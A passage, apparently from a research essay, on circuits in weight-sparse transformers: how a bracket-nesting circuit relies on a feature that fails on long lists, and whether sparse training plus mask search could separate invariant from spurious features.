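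One circuit relies on a feature that stops working under new conditions. To decide whether a list is nested, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. Two brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 symbols but only 0.02 among 100. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would fail on long lists. It did, and so did similarly capable dense models. By reading the circuit, they had found a spurious feature that nobody had planted, though they did not try to remove it.

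*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the nonzero weights in these models have an understandable role on their own, while the same was not true of the dense models it tested. This is a more direct reason to expect masks to work better in weight-sparse models, because deleting a weight that has a single role is less likely to disturb other features.

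Gao and colleagues describe their models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and have had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse training alone may also do little to prevent reliance on spurious features, since limiting the size of ordinary networks barely helped on the two-class coloured digits. It could still help a later search separate invariant features from spurious ones more cleanly. One could test this by training a weight-sparse network and a dense one on the same biased digits and running the same mask search on both.
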